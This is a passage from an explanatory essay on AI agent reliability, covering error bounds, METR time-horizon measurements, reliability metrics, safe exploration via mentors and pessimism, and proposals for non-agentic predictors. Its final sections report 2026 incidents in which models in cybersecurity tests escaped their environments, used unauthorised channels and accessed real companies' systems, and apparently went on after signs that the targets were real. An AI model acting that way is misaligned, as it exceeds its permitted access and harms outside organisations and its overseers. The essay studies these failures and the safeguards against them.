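| Error in each credence (ε) | Most the agent can lose, out of 100 | Average loss that random errors can cause |
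|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 11 |

The losses from random errors are smaller, but never by more than a factor of 16. Tětek and colleagues use a similar case, in which the agent misjudges rewards instead of probabilities, to explain why the errors don't cancel out. Suppose one action is worth 0.50 and another 0.48, and the agent overrates or underrates each by 0.01 at random. A quarter of the time it underrates the better action and overrates the worse one, so both look worth 0.49 and it may choose the worse. The rest of the time it chooses the better action, as it would have without the errors, so it gains nothing to offset the loss.

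The further ahead an agent plans, the more accurate its credences must be. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 1% error leaves almost no guarantee, because the bound on the loss is close to the maximum possible loss. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, and the agent loses at most about 1.7 units out of 10 from the same error.

This is a worst-case bound. The proof allows for environments where one misjudged event determines every later reward, and for agents whose credences never improve with experience. Most agents should lose less, at least where they can learn from their mistakes and undo them.

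An agent that can rewrite itself does no worse later on than at the start if it always chooses the best plan by its own credences. The paper's main warning is that such an agent may deteriorate if it sometimes chooses slightly inferior plans, because it gives little weight to harm in the distant future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a change that loses only one unit of discounted value could leave the agent worthless after about 460 steps.

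### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

METR has tested how success falls with task length in practice by timing skilled people on software tasks and then running AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The agent usually works faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

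In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is like a half-life. The 80% horizon should then be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

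We would expect a constant failure rate if a task consists of many small subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence for this, and as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed under 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord noted that this might only reflect a mixture of more and less able people.

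In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, on which the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^((t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. At ten times its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant rate would succeed 0.1% of the time, one with a k of 0.6 would succeed 6% of the time, and a person with a k of 0.37 would succeed 20% of the time.

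The table compares both versions with METR's estimates for three models made by the company Anthropic.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at least 5 hours | at least 2.4 hours |

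A constant failure rate fits the oldest model quite well but badly overestimates what the newer two can do reliably. Opus 4.5 does worse at 80% than even a k of 0.6 predicts. Ord had expected its k to be closer to that of people, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He thought there might be too little data on any one model.

### Does the failure rate really fall?

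An agent's failure rate can appear to fall during a task even if the agent isn't becoming more reliable. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half a constant rate of 1.9%. An agent then completes 53% of tasks with 100 steps and 18% of tasks with 1,000 steps. Someone who assumed a single constant rate based on the 100-step result would have predicted 0.2% for the longer tasks. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are ones with the lower error rate.

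Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR uses can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, and suggests using repeated attempts instead. If the rate within each task is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at one-hour tasks exactly as often as in one attempt at two-hour tasks. If the rate falls, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first, so a single task would have to last more than two hours to be as hard as two one-hour attempts.

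In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the most capable models, succeeding twice was usually as likely as succeeding once at a task less than twice as long, which suggests a rising failure rate. But in the newer of METR's two data sets, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that nothing but the task itself makes attempts succeed or fail together. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

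The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

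### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. The version of its test that METR introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In May, when it added Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

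The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because too few people had completed them or their times weren't usable. Some successes may not be real either. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Counting false successes would make the longest horizons look better than they are.

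METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new results from a test with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

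If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, we can infer little from it about what such a model can do dependably. At a constant failure rate, the model would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. With a k of 0.6, it would be about two minutes. Hamilton found that his curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the scoring were wrong on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent would appear to fall short of 99%.

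The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Such work is harder to check, so an agent has fewer chances to find its errors before it builds on them. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are much shorter. He writes that, at 80% success, OpenAI's figures for its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

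### Measuring reliability separately from success

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with small changes in its instructions and tools (robustness), predict when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do limited harm when it fails (safety).

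They turned these requirements into twelve measures. To measure the consistency of results, they ran each task several times, calculated the share p of successful runs for each task, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent with a 50% success rate scores 1 if it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, but 0 if it completes every task in half of its runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the others.

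Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. All the models were inconsistent, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models committed fewer violations, such as changing a booking without permission. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

The models' confidence became better calibrated, but this didn't always help to identify failures. Like the forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every morning, a well-calibrated agent may report the same confidence every time, so a user can't tell which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often an agent was more confident about a task it had completed than about one it had failed. Recent models improved on this measure in customer service but not in the research tasks, where some of the newest did worse than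 older ones.

The slow progress in consistency may partly reflect how the study measures it. An agent that always fails every task gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while a better agent that completes each task 90% of the time scores only 0.64. The results on rewording and confidence don't have this problem, and they show weaknesses that the success rate alone would not reveal. The study covers only two sets of tasks, however, and its safety measure relies on a language model's judgement.

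### Where an agent needs to be accurate

An agent doesn't have to be equally accurate about everything. If a task has 100 steps but a mistake would ruin it at only ten of them, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 90% of the time without any checking. An agent that rebooks a flight must get the date and the passenger's name right, but can be wrong about the type of aircraft. However, an agent may not know in advance which beliefs the task will depend on.

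Knowing which steps are doubtful also saves a lot of checking. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. The agent gets 80 steps right 99.9% of the time and the other 20 right only 95.4% of the time, so it averages 99% per step and completes the task 36% of the time. Using a check that repairs 90% of errors on every step raises this to 90%. If the agent has time to check only 20 steps, it succeeds about 43% of the time when it picks them at random and 84% of the time when it picks the 20 doubtful ones.

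An agent can be allowed more failures when someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and fails unpredictably on the rest, may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. A programmer who reviews each change before using it can reject the bad ones. An agent that pays refunds by itself has nobody to catch its mistakes, so it needs to decline or refer cases it is unsure of and avoid payments it couldn't recover.

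## Exploring when mistakes cannot be undone

A diner who picks a bad restaurant can go somewhere else tomorrow, but a self-driving car can't undo a crash by driving well afterwards. Methods such as upper confidence bounds learn by trying every option, which works because the agent can always try again. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that no single mistake is too harmful.

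### The assumption that every mistake is recoverable

Researchers make this assumption in several ways. Some return the agent to its starting point from time to time. Others assume ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any situation to any other. Still others compare the agent only with the best it could do from where it is now. By that standard, a driver who has wrecked his car performs perfectly if he then does as well as anyone could with a wrecked car.

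*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why an agent needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. No method of exploring can help, because the agent can't go back after trying a door. Better reasoning can't help either, because the agent has no evidence favoring one door over the other. A credence of 0.5 that each door leads to high rewards is right for that evidence, but the agent still chooses the wrong door half the time.

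When a mistake cannot be undone, an agent has to find out which actions are dangerous without trying them. Its designers can tell it in advance, if they know, or someone can help it while it learns.

### Why a guarantee of optimality makes an agent try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens to agents that explore thoroughly in a world with traps. These agents learn from rewards and are "asymptotically optimal". In the strong sense, the gap between the reward an agent can expect and the best it could get from its present position shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in any world that a computer could simulate. In the weak sense, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero.

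This requirement sets no deadline and ignores mistakes along the way, but it still forces the agent to keep exploring. Suppose a lever has given nothing on 1,000 pulls. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, the next pull starts an endless stream of maximum rewards. An agent that has given up on the lever would fall short in that world forever, so it is not optimal in every world. The same argument applies after 1,001 pulls, and to any plan a computer could carry out. The agent therefore has to try every such plan infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps returning. The proof assumes that the agent's actual world doesn't already offer near-maximum rewards forever, since the agent would then have no reason to look for anything better.

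Suppose one of these plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. Since the agent never stops trying the plan, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it stops getting opportunities to try. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach anything that could destroy it. They chose the word because an advanced agent would have to lose many of its abilities to end up that way, but they accept that it doesn't suit a chess program.

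The agent keeps pulling the lever because its designers required it to do as well as possible in every computable world, not because it has a false belief. It may think the chance of a reward is one in a billion. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he would never know for certain.

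An agent that only maximises its expected reward can make the same choice. In an example from the article, one option pays half a point a day. Another pays nothing until some unknown day and one point a day from then on. The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that this day will never come and 1/4 that it has already come, and it weights each day's reward 10% less than the previous day's. Trying the second option once at the start gives an average value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the option will ever pay drops to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the option and will never find out if it starts to pay on day 200.

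The second option in this example is harmless. The case for stopping is stronger when a trial could be fatal. An agent that learns only by trying things, and wants to survive, must therefore leave some questions open. Some of its credences may stay inaccurate forever as a result, but it doesn't need any false outright beliefs.

The theorem concerns unlimited time and gives no estimate of how soon disaster comes. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. If designers told an agent that cliffs are dangerous, it would not have to test them, but this would protect it only from dangers the designers thought of.

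### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Another remedy is to let a person do the exploring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent called BoMAI, which works in episodes of fixed length. Before each episode, it calculates how much it expects its credences to change if a human mentor chooses all the actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand the episode to the mentor. Otherwise it chooses the actions that maximise its reward for the episode according to the model of the world it finds most probable.

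BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of handing an episode to the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the squares of these chances over all episodes has a finite expected value. The mentor may still be needed indefinitely. If the chance were 1 in 10 for the tenth episode, 1 in 100 for the hundredth and so on, the sum of squares would be finite, but the mentor would lead about seven of the first 1,000 episodes and 14 of the first million.

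They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers. To make this likely, the agent has to consider so many descriptions that no real computer could run it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter built a simpler version of a similar agent, Mentee, and tested it on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and others, about one in five, were traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more on average than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including one that used Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps.

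The mentor in this test had perfect knowledge of the dangers, which a human mentor wouldn't have. The agent is also guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor, so it may miss opportunities that the mentor never tries. Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own estimates, it can still enter a trap it has wrongly judged harmless. A mentor may also avoid some dangers just because they are complicated or unfamiliar. For example, a person who has never thought of mixing two cleaning products gives the agent no sign that mixing them is dangerous.

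### Acting on the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make the agent's own choices safer. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose worst predicted result across these models is best.

Suppose a warehouse robot's usual route is worth 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no reward ever again and 1 is the maximum. The robot is 97% confident that a new route is worth 0.8, but it sees a 3% chance that the floor there will collapse, which would make the route worth 0. On average the new route is worth 0.776. If β is 99%, the robot has to consider the collapse, so it keeps to its usual route and gives up 0.276 on average. It would do this however good the new route might be. If β is 95%, the more probable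 model is enough by itself, so the robot ignores the possible collapse and takes the new route. Pessimism therefore protects an agent only if β is high enough to include the danger, and it can then also lead the agent to refuse risks worth taking.

A high β provides a guarantee about events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause such an event is at most

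(1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial credence in one particular false model. This model agrees with the truth until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Since the event has never happened, no observation can tell the false model from the true one. As long as the false model is among those the agent considers, the agent will either avoid the event or hand the decision to a mentor.

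The guarantee can require extreme caution. If w is 1 in 100,000 and the designers want the probability to be at most 1%, β has to be 99.99999%. A period of training led by the mentor would help, because it would raise the agent's credence in the true model. It would also raise the agent's credence in the false one.

The method's main attraction is that designers don't have to describe the event in advance. But for the same reason, its guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both the first cure for a disease and the first explosion in a laboratory to its mentor, because both are unprecedented.

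A pessimistic agent therefore acts on an inaccurate view of the world because its errors are safer. The walker who steps away from sticks does the same, and neither she nor the agent has to believe the worst. The agent keeps ordinary credences, which it uses to decide when to ask the mentor, and is pessimistic only in choosing its own actions. An upper confidence bound makes an agent optimistic instead, and Cohen and Hutter based their agent on an earlier optimistic one.

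The agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, the pessimistic agent will in the long run choose the better action more than half the time. But the full method needs far too much computation to be practical, and the guarantee that the agent will match the mentor sets no limit on how long this may take. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which always assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

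### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

At each step, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It asks when its situation isn't similar enough to those it already knows, and doesn't calculate credences over whole worlds. Its aim is to get through all the steps without a catastrophe. Ordinary low regret only requires the average error rate to fall towards zero, which isn't enough for this because small chances of catastrophe add up over many steps.

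Their negative result is that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their positive result requires two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a rule simple enough that the agent could learn it from examples if mistakes were harmless. The second, called local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of catastrophe rises by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. For example, an agent that has seen a surgeon close a three-centimetre cut can probably use the same method on a slightly longer one, but it should ask before treating a burn.

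Plaut and colleagues describe an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero under these assumptions as the number of steps grows, while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent needs no prior knowledge of its surroundings and never gets to start again.

Learning can be very slow, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit on regret over T steps grows roughly as

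T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Halving the limit on the average loss per step takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about four million times as many with ten. This limit is a worst-case guarantee, so an agent might learn much faster in practice.

The agent also has to recognise what is unfamiliar, but two situations can look the same to it and differ in an important way, such as whether a mistake would be permanent. Since Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor, their guarantee doesn't protect it from the mentor's mistakes.

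### A predictor that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose separating prediction from action. Their "Scientist AI" would not be an agent. One use would be to help researchers build more capable systems safely, without relying on agents to do that work.

A predictor can become something like an agent if it does better by influencing what it predicts. Emily, for example, improved her Brier score by making the children come out of the summerhouse. Bengio and colleagues suggest two precautions. The system's training objective could be independent of its interactions with the real world, so that changing the world would not improve its score. Users could also restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

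A system of this kind could also check an agent's plans. If it estimated a 2% chance that the next step would do permanent harm, and the limit were 0.1%, the agent would have to stop. This requires accurate credences that reflect the system's uncertainty. Optimism, pessimism and false beliefs are unnecessary because a separate rule would decide how much risk is acceptable.

Under the proposal, the system loses the ability to learn by acting. With no information about the two doors, the best possible predictor can only give each a credence of 0.5, and someone else has to decide whether to open one. People would also lose the speed and convenience of having an agent act for them. If they connect the predictor to an agent to get these back, the agent can still do harm that the predictor fails to foresee.

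### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said that the main cause was an unreleased research model and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. It wrote that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", including communicating through unauthorised channels and gaining access to other organisations' systems.

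Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI said that the models had no malicious intent, and its account is mainly about what they were allowed to do. A model could know that a system was real and still wrongly believe it was allowed to use it to solve the problem, or ignore whether this was allowed. OpenAI's staff also misjudged the situation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

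The incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) adds that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. In each case, the model had been given an exercise and told that its environment was simulated and had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

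Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, and reports that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. So unlike OpenAI's account, Anthropic's describes models that mistook real systems for simulated ones, at least at first. Their actions alone can't show whether they believed this outright or were just following the instructions. But if a model did believe it, that model was in the same position as the woman who trusted the falsified mileage, because its evidence supported something false.

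Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The misleading instructions can explain why a model began attacking, but they are a much weaker excuse for continuing after those signs appeared.

### A higher standard for some beliefs

Suppose that completing a step of an exercise is worth 1 point, and taking the same step against a real company does 1,000 points of harm. By the threshold rule for belief, an agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9% confident that the target is simulated. If it can also pause and get a reliable answer, and doing so loses 0.2 points, it should skip the check only if it is more than 99.98% confident, because at any lower confidence the expected harm is more than 0.2 points.

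A single observation can take an agent from above this standard to below it. Suppose the agent is 99.99% confident that the target is simulated, and then sees something that is 100 times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence falls to about 99%. That is high enough for most purposes, but here it is a reason to stop. An agent that had stored "this is a simulation" as a settled fact might not reconsider.

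An agent can't apply this standard to everything, because it would spend most of its time checking. It doesn't need to, since a badly formatted file or a wrong guess about a restaurant is easy to fix. It needs the higher standard for beliefs about whether an action is permitted, whether its target is real and whether its effects can be undone. Other errors are easy to fix only if these beliefs are correct. For example, an agent with a backup can safely take less care over which files it deletes, but if it is wrong about having the backup, every careless deletion is permanent.

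An agent can settle whether something is permitted by asking the person entitled to decide. Asking is less useful for the other two questions, because that person may also be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, a model that asked whether its surroundings were simulated would probably have been told again that they were. The agent or its designers need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as a test that the network connection is closed or a trial restore from the backup.

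When such evidence is missing, an agent can treat its surroundings as real without believing that they are. This would have prevented the three incidents, but it would also rule out most useful cybersecurity tests, because in them a model has to attack something. Testers therefore need barriers that work whatever the model believes. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents making a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not her neck. Test environments for AI agents serve the same purpose, but in Anthropic's case the testers were also wrong about how safe the environment was.
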